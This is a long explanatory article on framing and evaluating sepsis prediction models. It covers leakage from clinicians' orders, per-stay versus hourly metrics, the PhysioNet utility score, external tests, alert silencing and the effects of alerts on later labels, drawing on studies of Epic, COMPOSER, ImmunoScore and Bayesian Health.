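Removing orders from the inputs is the easiest change, but it keeps the six samples from after the doctor acted. Those samples may contain a lactate result or extra vital signs that exist only because the doctor was worried. Prasad and colleagues went further and used only information that staff collect from nearly every patient on arrival, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. Their test-set AUROC was 0.77. Adding three yes-or-no questions and a note of major chronic illness raised it to 0.83. Chart reviewers answered the questions, so the study doesn't show how well busy nurses would answer them.

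At the lower of two thresholds, the version with questions averaged 79% sensitivity and 67% specificity across four hospitals. The study deliberately included many likely sepsis cases, but if only 5% of patients had sepsis, the positive predictive value would be about 11%. Prasad and colleagues suggest using such a model to decide who needs a lactate test or another set of vital signs, which is reasonable because the score doesn't depend on either.

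Ending each stay at the first antibiotic order removes all later samples, including half of this patient's positives. The remaining positives are the earliest and hardest to classify. A patient whose doctor orders antibiotics on arrival contributes no positives. The developer must also end the stays of patients without sepsis at their first antibiotic order. Otherwise, every remaining sample with an antibiotic order is negative, and the algorithm will learn that antibiotics indicate a low risk of sepsis.

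The results also depend on which clinical order is used to mark when clinicians first suspected sepsis. If a hospital tests lactate by protocol, cutting off the data at the lactate order would exclude the later part of many stays before anyone was worried. The cutoff can also come too late, because a doctor may suspect sepsis for hours before ordering anything. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the sign of recognition in advance and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives.

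Moving onset to the first order keeps all 12 positives and shifts them earlier. The developer can still use the full sepsis criteria to decide which patients count as cases, and use the order only to set the time of onset. But the model then learns doctors' delays too. The developer also has to use the earliest order. If onset is the first dose of antibiotics and the doctor ordered lactate two hours before, the lactate order becomes an input again. Results for Epic's version 2 suggest that a model need not depend heavily on what happens after doctors recognize sepsis, since its AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when Wong and colleagues moved onset to the first such order.

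### A benchmark built from clinicians' actions

A developer can also train a second model on clinicians' actions alone and see how much the full model adds. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, did this for three outcomes other than sepsis, using 42.9 million admissions to American hospitals. Their model used demographics, admission details and the hospital's charges from the first calendar day. The charges showed, for example, that staff had ordered a troponin test, but not its result. The model had no vital signs, laboratory values or notes.

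| Outcome | AUROC from actions and admission data | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should beat such a benchmark. They consider the two columns close, but for deaths the action-based model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly and the full-record model 5%, less than half the error rate. The comparison is also inexact, because the full-record results came from other patients at two hospitals, and the action-based model had only half an hour of charges for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. The action-based model's inputs also included age and whether the admission was an emergency, so the first column doesn't measure clinicians' suspicion alone.

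A developer could make a cleaner comparison for sepsis by training two models on the same samples, one with all the inputs and one with only the record of which tests and drugs staff ordered. If the full model's AUROC is no higher than the other's, that score gives no evidence that the full model has learned anything from patients' physiology.

### The case for keeping orders

Orders are evidence about the patient, and discarding them can make predictions worse. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, note that human experts use such information all the time, as when a radiologist wants to know who requested an X-ray and why. Lasko and colleagues see no reason to forbid a model from doing the same, and warn that removing every pattern that depends on hospital routine could badly damage performance.

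Whether an alert is redundant also depends on who reads it. The doctor on the invented ward knows about the suspicion at hour 34, but a pharmacist, a hospital-wide sepsis team or the doctor on the next shift may not. An alert at hour 35 can inform them, and it may speed up the antibiotics or bring a second opinion. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also see a use for action-based models in planning beds and staff, where a manager needs to know how ill the patients are even if their doctors already know.

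The accuracy of a model that relies on orders depends on local testing habits. Suppose doctors at a second hospital worry about the same patients as doctors at the first, but their protocol calls for lactate tests in 60% of the patients who don't worry them. A lactate order then multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 1.4 instead of 5.3. A model from the first hospital would still treat each order as strong evidence of sepsis and would raise false alarms for patients tested routinely.

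## How the test is framed

Developers frame the problem once for training and again for testing. For the test, they decide which of the model's scores to use and what counts as a correct alert. These choices can greatly change the reported AUROC and PPV, even though the model stays the same.

### One set of scores, five results

Suppose a model scores all sixteen patients on the invented ward every hour, and every score above a threshold is an alert. The septic patient's score crosses the threshold at hour 36, four hours before onset, and stays above it. Twelve of the other patients' scores never cross it. The remaining three patients' scores each cross it five times, for six hours at a time, giving 90 false hourly alerts in 1,800 hours. None of these false alerts occurs at hour 28 or hour 36.

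*Encounter-level evaluation* scores the model once per hospital stay, usually by its highest score. *Prediction-level evaluation* uses every score the model gives. The table also includes tests at a fixed time before onset, with the controls scored at the same hour. Another test in the table counts each continuous period with scores above the threshold as one alert.

| Method | Septic cases or hours caught | Alerts that are correct (PPV) |
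|---|---|---|
| Per stay | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Per prediction, 12-hour window | 4 of 12 | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| 12 hours before onset | 0 of 1 | No alerts |
| 4 hours before onset | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Per spell | 1 of 1 | 1 of 16 (6%) |

All five results are correct. A doctor choosing patients for a watch list needs the 25% figure, because one in four patients on the list will become septic. A nurse who answers each new alert needs the 6% figure, or the 4% figure if the system repeats the alert every hour. Nobody on the ward can use the fixed-time results, which range from useless to perfect depending on how far back the developer counts.

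### Epic's version 2

Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 of Epic's model both per stay and per prediction. Their data came from live use at four American health systems and covered 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis. At each site, they chose the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of septic stays before onset, then applied the same threshold to individual predictions. The table gives the results for the University of Michigan.

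| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per stay | 0.82 | 60% | 83% | 13% |
| Per prediction, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 25% | 96% | 2% |
| Per prediction, next 12 hours | 0.75 | 22% | 96% | 3% |
| Per prediction, whole stay | 0.72 | 19% | 96% | 13% |

Scoring each prediction instead of each stay lowers sensitivity to 25%, because every low score in the four hours before onset counts as a miss. When stays are scored, one high score is enough to catch a septic patient. Specificity rises because only 4% of individual scores were false alerts, while 17% of the stays without sepsis had at least one. PPV falls because positives are much rarer. About 4% of the stays had sepsis, but only about one prediction in 400 came within four hours of onset, judging by the published figures.

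The other sites show the same pattern. Across all four, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction with a 4-hour window. PPV was 13% to 26% per stay and 2% to 4% per prediction. With the 4-hour window, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find a correct one.

The choice of test changes which site the model does better at. The model did better at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta than at Oregon Health & Science University when scored per stay (0.90 against 0.85), but worse when scored per prediction over the whole stay (0.76 against 0.79).

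Per-stay scoring also counts very early alerts as successes. In a quarter of the septic stays that the model flagged in Oregon, the first alert came more than 81 hours before onset. With a 12-hour window, these alerts would count as false alarms. Some of these patients may not have had an infection yet when the alert appeared.

Differences in length of stay make the per-stay AUROCs hard to compare across sites. As in the Michigan test of version 1, a patient who stays longer has more chances to get a high score. Stays without sepsis lasted a median of about 17 hours at Michigan, nearly twice the median time to sepsis onset, and 24 hours in Oregon, more than three times the median time to onset. At Emory and at MetroHealth in Cleveland, the median was about 5 hours, close to the median time to onset. This put the model at a greater disadvantage at Michigan and in Oregon, which had the lowest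 per-stay AUROCs.

This can't be the whole explanation, because those two sites also had the lowest AUROCs with the 4-hour window. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognizing sepsis that develops outside the hospital. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon.

### Why a longer window raises PPV

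PPV with a 4-hour window is the chance that a patient with an alert will become septic within four hours. If the patient becomes septic nine hours after the alert, the alert is false under a 4-hour window and correct under a 12-hour one. Lengthening the window can turn false alerts into correct ones but never the reverse, so PPV cannot fall at a fixed threshold.

The AUROC and sensitivity usually fall, because the added positives come from earlier hours, when many patients still had low scores.

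Michigan's PPV rose from 2% to 13% as the window lengthened, although each alert became slightly less informative. An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is about 6 for the 4-hour window (25% divided by 4%) and about 5 for the whole stay (19% divided by 4%). The higher PPV therefore came entirely from the larger share of positives in the longer window. A PPV of 13% over the whole stay may help staff choose which patients to watch, but a nurse can't use it to decide how soon to act.

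### Patients missing from the test

A test can also leave out patients whom the model could not have helped. Wong and colleagues discarded first-hour scores from patients without a blood count, so they also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This exclusion removed 9.8% of septic encounters at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

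If these patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of prediction, because the model had almost no time to make one. But the lower figures are more relevant to a hospital that wants to know how many of its septic patients would trigger an alert before onset. The gap also depends on how quickly a hospital runs blood counts, which is unrelated to the algorithm.

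When Wong and colleagues tested the model against clinicians' recognition of sepsis, the AUROC per stay fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the septic patients the model flagged, the median time from alert to recognition ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan, with the alert coming first.

These results suggest that version 2 can identify patients before staff act, but the alerts were live during the study. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 requires, making the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, and the sites had already been using version 1 in the same workflow, so any added effect was probably small. Their data can't show how much both versions influenced doctors' orders.

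### A new test or a new hospital?

Models usually do worse outside the hospital that supplied their training data. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of sepsis prediction in *npj Digital Medicine*. The median AUROC was 0.886 at six hours before onset but 0.783 in external tests that covered the whole stay. This difference of 0.10 can't be attributed to the new hospitals alone, because the time window also changed.

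A pooled average is also a poor guide to how well a model will perform at one hospital. In the review by Lee and colleagues, the average AUROC for windows longer than 4 hours was 0.926, but the 95% prediction interval, the estimated range for a new study, was 0.685 to 0.986.

The Berlin study, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, comes closer to separating the two effects. Its researchers trained neural networks on Boston data and tested them, without retraining, on 40,132 stays in Berlin, 10.3% of them with sepsis. They used the same tests on both datasets. When they scored every hour with a 6-hour prediction window, the AUROC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin.

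About a third of that 0.17 gap came from the easy hours before the controls' discharge. When the researchers ended the controls' records at onset times taken from septic patients, the AUROC fell by 0.06 in Boston and barely changed in Berlin, which left a gap of 0.11.

The remaining 0.11 reflects more than the move to different patients. The researchers had no culture data for Berlin, so they inferred infection there from at least three days of antibiotics. Differences in laboratory routines may also matter, especially since the model's inputs indicated which values were missing.

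Changing only the test had a comparable effect. In Berlin, the AUROC was 0.06 lower with the fixed-time test than with hourly scores. Using the highest score per stay gave about the same AUROC as hourly scores, but ending the controls' records earlier raised it by 0.08, to about 0.75, because the controls then had fewer chances of a high score. The test can also change which model a developer would choose. The neural network beat logistic regression in every main comparison except the fixed-time test in Berlin with the controls' full records.

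The researchers also lengthened the prediction window to as much as 100 hours to check whether the model was detecting approaching sepsis. The AUROC fell towards 0.5 in Berlin, as it should if there is little sign of sepsis four days ahead, but stayed well above 0.5 in Boston. The model may have learned which Boston patients were generally frail, or patterns specific to that hospital.

In practice, the lower AUROC meant more false alerts. At a threshold that caught 80% of positive hours, each patient without sepsis triggered an average of 0.25 alerts per hour in Boston and 0.55 in Berlin. A Berlin unit with 20 such patients would get 11 false alerts an hour. The researchers reduced the number of alerts with a rule that silenced repeats, but such a rule doesn't make the model better at telling patients apart.

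### Replaying a ward hour by hour

A developer can estimate how a model would perform in use by replaying old records as if they were happening live. Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, did this for a model they had built at a hospital in St. Louis. They first trained and tested it on one sample per stay. For septic patients, they took the sample six hours before onset. For the others, they usually counted back from the middle of the stay. The model's AUROC on this test was 0.862.

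They then ran the model every hour through 17,441 test stays, a total of 2.4 million patient-hours, and recorded the first alert in each stay. They ignored hours when an alert would have been inappropriate, such as when a patient was already on antibiotics. The model flagged 388 of the 557 septic stays (69.7%) and 3,144 of the 16,884 non-septic stays, for a PPV of 11.0%.

Yu and colleagues had chosen the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, 0.346, in the one-sample test. The replay results work out to an F1 of 0.19. In the replay, each patient had many chances to trigger a false alert instead of one.

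The original sampling may have made this worse. The model's most important input was the time since admission, and septic patients stayed a median of 12.9 days, compared with 3.9 days for the others. In the one-sample test, a control who went home on day four had a sample from about day two. In the replay, every patient who stayed long enough reached the later hours that the model associated with sepsis.

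Even the PPV of 11.0% counts alerts that came long before sepsis as correct. Only 6.9% of flagged patients became septic within 48 hours of their first alert, and a quarter of the 388 correct alerts came more than three days before onset.

Yu and colleagues emphasize the broader result that 29.1% of flagged patients had a sepsis-related treatment or outcome within 48 hours. Most of these patients had a culture taken, which doctors also order for many people who turn out not to have an infection. The 29.1% is hard to interpret without the same rate for patients who had no alert.

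### Counting events and alarms

Developers can also choose between models by whether each event had a timely alarm. *Development of continuous warning system for timely prediction of septic shock* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of shock events with at least one alarm in the eight hours before, and the share of alarms that were timely, excluding alarms during ongoing shock.

The researchers trained models with many combinations of algorithm, prediction window and rules about which hours to include. With advice from clinicians, they called a combination clinically usable if the resulting model gave timely warning of at least 90% of shock events and at least 20% of its alarms were timely.

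Kim and colleagues then tested whether ranking by more familiar measures would have identified the same combinations. For each measure, they selected as many top-ranked combinations as there were usable ones, then counted how many usable ones were missing. Prediction-level AUPRC and F1 each missed 70% of the usable combinations. Encounter-level F1 missed 91%, and encounter-level AUROC missed all of them.

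These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If only a tenth of the combinations were usable, choosing at random would miss 90% of them on average, so a measure that missed 70% would still be informative. The cutoffs are also strict, since a model that warned of 89% of events counts as unusable. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who selects models by AUROC per stay could discard models that give better-timed alarms.

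The final system combined several of the best models, and results for the same alarms differed widely depending on the measure. It warned of 94% of shock events, but only 20% of its alarms were timely. Its PPV per stay was 52%, partly because 37% of the stays in the dataset included septic shock. Only 49% of shock events had a timely alarm before staff started treatment with fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure.

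Performance at the bedside would probably be worse. Kim and colleagues filled gaps in laboratory results partly by copying later values backwards, and estimated missing vital signs from the readings before and after. Both methods can leak future information into the model's inputs. All the combinations used data prepared this way, so a leak is a bigger problem for the 94% than for the comparison of measures.

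### Points for timing

The organizers of the PhysioNet 2019 challenge wanted a single score that rewarded early alerts and penalized late and false ones. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe the *utility score* they designed. Each model had to decide every hour whether to raise an alert, and each decision gained or lost points:

- For a patient who becomes septic, an alert earns 0 points twelve hours before onset, rising to 1 point at six hours before and falling back to 0 at three hours after.
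- Having no alert costs nothing until six hours before onset. The penalty then grows steadily to 2 points at three hours after.
- An alert costs 0.05 points if the patient never becomes septic or if onset is more than twelve hours away.
- Having no alert for a patient who never becomes septic scores 0.

PhysioNet's *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019) gives the formula for the final score:

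normalized score = (model's total − total with no alerts) / (best possible total − total with no alerts)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that never raises an alert scores 0. A model can score below 0 if its false alerts lose more points than its correct alerts gain.

On the invented ward, the model alerts for the septic patient every hour from hour 36, and that patient's hours count toward the score up to hour 43. The alerts from hour 36 to hour 43 add 3.11 points, and the missing alert at hour 35 subtracts 0.22, which leaves 2.89. The 90 false alerts for the other patients subtract 4.5, so the model's total is −1.61. The total would be −10 with no alerts, and the best possible total is 7.5. The normalized score is therefore (−1.61 + 10) / (7.5 + 10), or 0.48. With three times as many false alerts, it would be −0.03, slightly below the score of 0 for no alerts.

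The score barely penalizes very early alerts. If the model instead alerts for the septic patient every hour from admission, the 27 alerts that come too early subtract only 1.35 points in total, while the later ones earn the full 7.5. With the same 90 false alerts for the other patients, the normalized score rises from 0.48 to 0.67. An alert that has been on for a day and a half therefore scores higher than one that appears four hours before onset, although staff would probably have stopped paying attention to the earlier alert.

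Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, proved that a developer can maximize the utility score by weighting each training hour by the points a wrong decision at that hour would lose. A mistake at onset loses 1.67 points, 33 times as much as a mistake long before onset. The team trained its model with these weights and finished sixth of 78 teams, with a score of 0.332.

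Hammoud and colleagues examined each patient's first alert in one of their own test sets. Among the septic patients the model detected, the median first alert came 27 hours before onset. The model also flagged 45% of patients without sepsis at some point. Of 407 septic patients with records going back far enough, 283 had a higher score 15 hours before onset than at onset. The researchers attribute this to the weights, since raising a patient's scores throughout the stay adds little penalty if it also raises them at onset.

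The utility score also depends on the alert threshold, which may not suit another hospital. The challenge teams had training data from two hospital systems but none from the third. Models with a higher AUROC tended to have a higher utility score at the first two, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84, but the correlation at the third was only 0.05. The models that ranked patients best at the first two generally did so at the third, with correlations of at least 0.94 between the hospitals' AUROC rankings.

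A likely explanation is that the teams' thresholds produced too many or too few alerts at the new hospital. A suitable threshold can vary widely between hospitals. With version 2 of Epic's model, the score that caught 60% of septic stays was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, even after each site had adjusted the model to its own patients.

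## Matching the framing to the place where the model runs

Lauritsen and colleagues argue that a model's framing must reflect the clinical environment where staff will use it. In one of their examples, from outside the hospital, a model could predict every month which people will soon need an avoidable hospital admission. But if only family doctors see the scores, it makes more sense to take one sample per visit, because nobody would see the scores between visits and each could be a false alarm. The developer of a sepsis model can similarly work out most of the framing by asking about the people who will get the score.

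### From the job to the framing

Prediction times depend on who receives the score and when they can act on it. A bedside nurse can respond at any hour, while doctors who review patients every morning need one score just before the round. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, finds that studies do not consistently address who gets the alert, what threshold should prompt action and whether staff can manage the number of alerts.

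The right target and prediction window depend on what the person receiving the prediction would do. If the response is antibiotics, the target should be sepsis that is present or a few hours away, because few doctors would treat an infection expected in two days. If the response is an extra set of vital signs or the removal of a catheter, a longer window is reasonable.

The observation window depends on which data exist by the prediction time. Lauritsen and colleagues advise against a 24-hour window if the signal appears only in the last six hours, unless the earlier hours contain useful baseline values.

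Finally, the number of alerts that staff can handle limits how low the threshold can be and how often the system can repeat an alert. The table applies these questions to three departments.

| | Emergency department | General ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Patient's nurse, who calls a doctor | Ward nurse, backed by a response team | Bedside nurse and unit doctors |
| Prediction times | Hourly from the first vital signs | After each set of observations or new blood result | Hourly, unless staff are already treating sepsis |
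| Observation window | Since arrival, plus past illnesses | 24 hours, plus the last earlier blood results | 24 hours, with trends |
| Prediction window | 4 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |

In the emergency department, many patients leave or move to a ward within hours, so a long prediction window would often outlast the visit. A lead window would also use up most of the warning time. In tests of COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, the median alert came 2.1 hours before the antibiotic order in emergency departments and 12.2 hours before it in intensive care (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). Many emergency patients already have sepsis when they arrive, so the developer should report detection and prediction separately.

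On a ward, nurses may wait up to 12 hours to recheck a patient whose vital signs are normal, and a 12-hour prediction window covers that gap. Blood tests may come only once a day, so an observation window shorter than a day would often contain no creatinine result. If nobody has checked a patient for perhaps eight hours, a timer should prompt the nurse to take new vital signs.

Intensive care has plenty of data and staff close by, but many patients there already have failing organs and are on antibiotics. The target should therefore be a new infection along with organ function that has worsened from the patient's own baseline. All these window lengths are starting points, and a developer should test nearby values on the same patients.

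### A prediction for every shift

*Deep Learning Model to Predict Serious Infection Among Children* (Tabaie, Orenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a model timed to fit hospital routine. It predicts whether a child with a central line, a tube into a large vein that can let bacteria into the blood, will develop a serious bloodstream infection within 48 hours. That window gives staff time to remove a risky line. The model makes a new prediction every 8 hours to match shift changes and rounds.

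However, the 8-hour intervals start at admission or when the line is inserted. A child admitted at 3 a.m. would get scores at 3 a.m., 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., regardless of when the hospital's shifts change. A developer could fix this by sampling at the actual shift changes.

On past records, the model had an AUROC of 0.993 and raised 0.049 false alarms per patient per day, or about one a day in a 20-bed unit. Tabaie and colleagues report a PPV of 7.7%, which they describe as 23 times the share of positive windows (0.34%). But that PPV is consistent with the reported sensitivity and specificity only if about 0.07% of the test windows were positive, so the 23-fold figure is unreliable.

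### Three systems in use

Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, Bayesian Health's monitor and COMPOSER predict different things. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the first two, and COMPOSER runs in San Diego.

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health monitor | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Sepsis now or within 24 hours | Sepsis now or within 24 hours | Sepsis within 4 hours |
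| Trigger | A blood culture order | New data in the record | Every hour |
| Patients | Adults with suspected infection | All adults in acute care | Adults in the emergency department |
| Output | One of four risk bands, once | A flag, which can recur | An alert when a nurse opens the chart |
| Evidence on patient outcomes | None from its validation study | Observational | Before-and-after study |

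Triggering the ImmunoScore on a blood culture order is useful because every patient in the data then has one, so the model can't use the order to separate positives from negatives. But the score does nothing for patients whom no doctor suspects of having sepsis. In authorizing the score, FDA (2024) restricted its use to patients with suspected sepsis and a culture order.

Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, tested the Sepsis ImmunoScore on 698 patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data and found an AUROC of 0.81. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it at the first evaluation. The AUROC was 0.84 for recognizing those patients and 0.76 for predicting the 52 later cases. The score requires procalcitonin and C-reactive protein blood tests, which not every patient has, and about 7% of potentially eligible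 patients lacked some required measurement. A later study, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, found that the score predicted better than six common biomarkers and scores. Neither result shows whether doctors treat patients better when they see the score.

Bayesian Health announced on May 12, 2026 that FDA had cleared its monitor. The supporting study covered 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, 233 of them with sepsis (FDA, 2026). The monitor flagged 79.4% of the septic encounters close to onset (sensitivity) and did not flag 89.5% of the others (specificity). The goal was for the lower end of both confidence intervals to exceed 80%, but sensitivity fell short. FDA cleared the device on the overall evidence, including the accuracy of individual flags.

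The study counted flags as correct if they came within 24 hours of onset, before or after, so the 79.4% includes both early warnings and flags raised once sepsis had begun. The company's announcement in Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, calls the monitor the first cleared product to flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it. FDA's summary confirms that clinicians don't have to suspect sepsis before the monitor can flag it, but gives no times from flag to first culture or antibiotic order. The monitor's inputs include medications and consult orders, which may reflect a clinician's suspicion.

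The choice of patients strongly affects how often a product's alerts are correct. If the ImmunoScore's top two bands count as an alert, 40% of its alerts were correct, compared with about 19% of the encounters the Bayesian monitor flagged. Yet a Bayesian flag multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 7.6, and an ImmunoScore alert by only 2.4. The ImmunoScore's alerts were correct more often because 22% of its patients had sepsis, compared with 3% of the Bayesian monitor's. The ImmunoScore also has a harder task, because a doctor had suspected infection even in its patients without sepsis.

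As evidence on survival, the company cites a 2022 study of 764,707 encounters, in which septic patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts in time. That study compared quick responses with slow or absent ones, and doctors who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways. Bhargava and colleagues, some of whom work for Prenosis, note that reviewers have questioned the study's control group. Cleveland Clinic (2025) reported ten times fewer false alerts and seven times as many cases flagged before antibiotics with Bayesian's system. These figures don't measure survival, and the hospital was also running other sepsis programs, including a dedicated response team.

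### COMPOSER's effect on deaths

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared deaths before and after two San Diego emergency departments began using COMPOSER in December 2022. In the next five months, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with 10.3% before. A statistical model that adjusted for season, severity and other factors forecast a rate of 11.4% without the alerts, so the estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 deaths. More than half of that reduction depends on the forecast that mortality would have risen without the alerts. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

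The number of alerts also raises doubts about the size of the effect. COMPOSER produced about 235 a month, or roughly 1,120 over the period, when 1,152 patients had sepsis. In earlier tests on emergency patients, about 20% of its alerts were correct. If the same share were correct in live use, the alerts flagged about 225 patients with sepsis, and preventing 22 deaths among them would have cut their mortality by nearly 10 percentage points. Either the live alerts were much more accurate, or something else explains part of the fall in deaths. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis. They did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

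The 2024 results apply to an earlier version of COMPOSER. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version, in which a language model checks COMPOSER's uncertain scores against 19 possible diagnoses.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of framing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts Epic's first model with TREWS, the system in the 2022 study, and suggests that designing TREWS with clinicians contributed to its better results. It also acknowledges that the two systems differ in training data, target, setting and institutional support. To measure the effect of framing on patients, a hospital would have to randomize wards between two versions of the same model that differ only in framing.

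### Thresholds and silencing

According to Lauritsen and colleagues, two basic ways to reduce false alarms without a better algorithm are to use the model less often and to change the threshold. A *silencing period*, which blocks repeat alerts for the same patient for a set time, has a similar effect.

The invented ward's 90 false hourly alerts came in 15 spells of six hours each. At that rate, 16 occupied beds would produce about 19 false alerts a day. The table shows the effect of silencing alerts, assuming the spells are far apart.

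| Silencing period | False alerts in all | False alerts per day | Alerts for the septic patient before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 19 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 15 | 3 | 1 |

The system flags the same four patients in every row, and the first alert for the septic patient still comes at hour 36. But silencing can delay a correct alert. If the septic patient's score had briefly crossed the threshold at hour 27 and a nurse had found nothing wrong, a 12-hour silencing period would have blocked further alerts until hour 39, one hour before onset. An 8-hour period would still have allowed the alert at hour 36.

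After a nurse answers an alert, COMPOSER sends no further alerts about the patient for 8 hours if the nurse suspects no infection, and for 12 hours if the nurse calls a doctor or treatment is already under way. The shorter period makes sense for a patient who seems free of infection, because one may develop later, while a doctor who already knows about the patient gains little from a repeat. The system also sends no alert if staff have already started the hospital's standard sepsis treatment. The 235 alerts a month came to about 1.65 per nurse, and nurses closed only 5.9% of them without an answer. At one hospital system, by contrast, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's model in 2023.

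In the Bayesian study, the model raised 1,895 flags across 7,732 encounters, and 221 of them were correct. At the same rate, a whole hospital with 200 new encounters a day would get about 49 flags a day, six of them correct. If each flag takes five minutes to check, staff would spend about four hours a day on them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the six patients the staff had already recognized.

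A hospital can also start from the number of alerts it can handle. Lauritsen and colleagues describe a study that fixed the number of alerts per hour and then counted how many septic patients the model caught early each day. This lets a hospital compare models at the same workload, which it can't do with an AUROC.

### Do training samples have to match?

Under a strict reading of Lauritsen and colleagues' principle, the training samples should resemble those the model will be used on. A looser view requires this only of the test samples, so developers could train on data from several departments, or on a more balanced mix of positives and negatives, as long as they recalibrate the model and test it the way the hospital will run it.

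One experiment could test these views against each other. A developer would train one model on hourly samples from the emergency department and another on hourly samples from the whole hospital, recalibrate both, and test them on the same later emergency patients with the same number of alerts. If matching the training data to the emergency department matters, the first model should catch more septic patients even after recalibration, which doesn't change how a model ranks patients. If broader training data helps, the second model should do at least as well, especially where the emergency department has few septic patients to learn from.

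COMPOSER's developers followed the looser view. They trained one model on pooled emergency and intensive care data, in batches that were half septic, although only about 4% to 5% of hourly samples in the test data were septic. They then tested it hour by hour in each department, with a separate threshold for each. The AUROC was 0.945 in the emergency department and 0.953 in intensive care, so a model trained this way can work well. The developers compared it with other algorithms and with Epic's model, but not with a version trained on one department alone. They also used a lenient scoring rule that counted alerts up to 48 hours before onset as correct.

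COMPOSER was trained on balanced batches, so its scores are too high to read as risks. The emergency test data had about 20 negatives per positive. After correcting the odds for that class balance, the emergency threshold of 0.414 corresponds to a risk of roughly 3.4%.

Balancing the classes doesn't always help. When Tabaie and colleagues discarded negative examples, the AUROC of their basic model fell from 0.893 to 0.857, though the confidence intervals overlap. Keeping all the data and changing the loss function worked better.

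The evidence suggests that a developer can correct for random resampling, but not for sampling backwards from the outcome. How well a developer can correct for adding patients from other departments depends on how similar those patients are to the ones the model will be used on.

A hospital may also change the trigger after training. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* uses the score from COMPOSER, which was built for hourly scoring, at the moment a clinician suspects sepsis. Patients with a score of 6 or more count as "sepsis probable", a category meant for people with at least a 50% chance of sepsis. Sepsis is much more common among suspected patients than in an average hour, so the same score corresponds to a different probability in each group, and the new use needs its own calibration. Hospitals can't always recalibrate a model.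 Bhargava and colleagues note that the ImmunoScore's authorization doesn't allow it.

### When alerts change the labels

Once a model is live, its alerts affect the data that developers later use to test and retrain it. Suppose the system alerts for 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis under ordinary care. Early antibiotics prevent organ failure in 5 of them, so their SOFA scores never rise and their labels are negative. PPV falls from 20% to 15% because the alerts worked. If the developer retrains on these records, the model learns to predict low risk for patients who look like those 5.

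Alerts can also raise PPV without the model getting any better. Suppose 10 of the other 80 patients have a SOFA rise from some other cause, and the alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for each of them. Those 10 now meet the Sepsis-3 rule, and PPV rises to 25%.

San Diego's team checks COMPOSER's sensitivity and PPV every two weeks and tracks the typical values of its inputs. These checks can detect a broken data feed or a change in patients, but PPV could also stay steady because two label effects cancel out. The FDA requires makers of sepsis software to monitor performance after launch and identify the sources of any change. Identifying those sources will be hard without some patients whose care the alerts did not influence.

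Alerts can change the trigger as well. If doctors start ordering cultures more freely because the ImmunoScore is available, a smaller share of the scored patients will have sepsis. The "high" band multiplies the odds by 2.1, which gives a risk of about 37% when 22% of scored patients have sepsis. If that share halved, the same band would mean a risk of about 21%.

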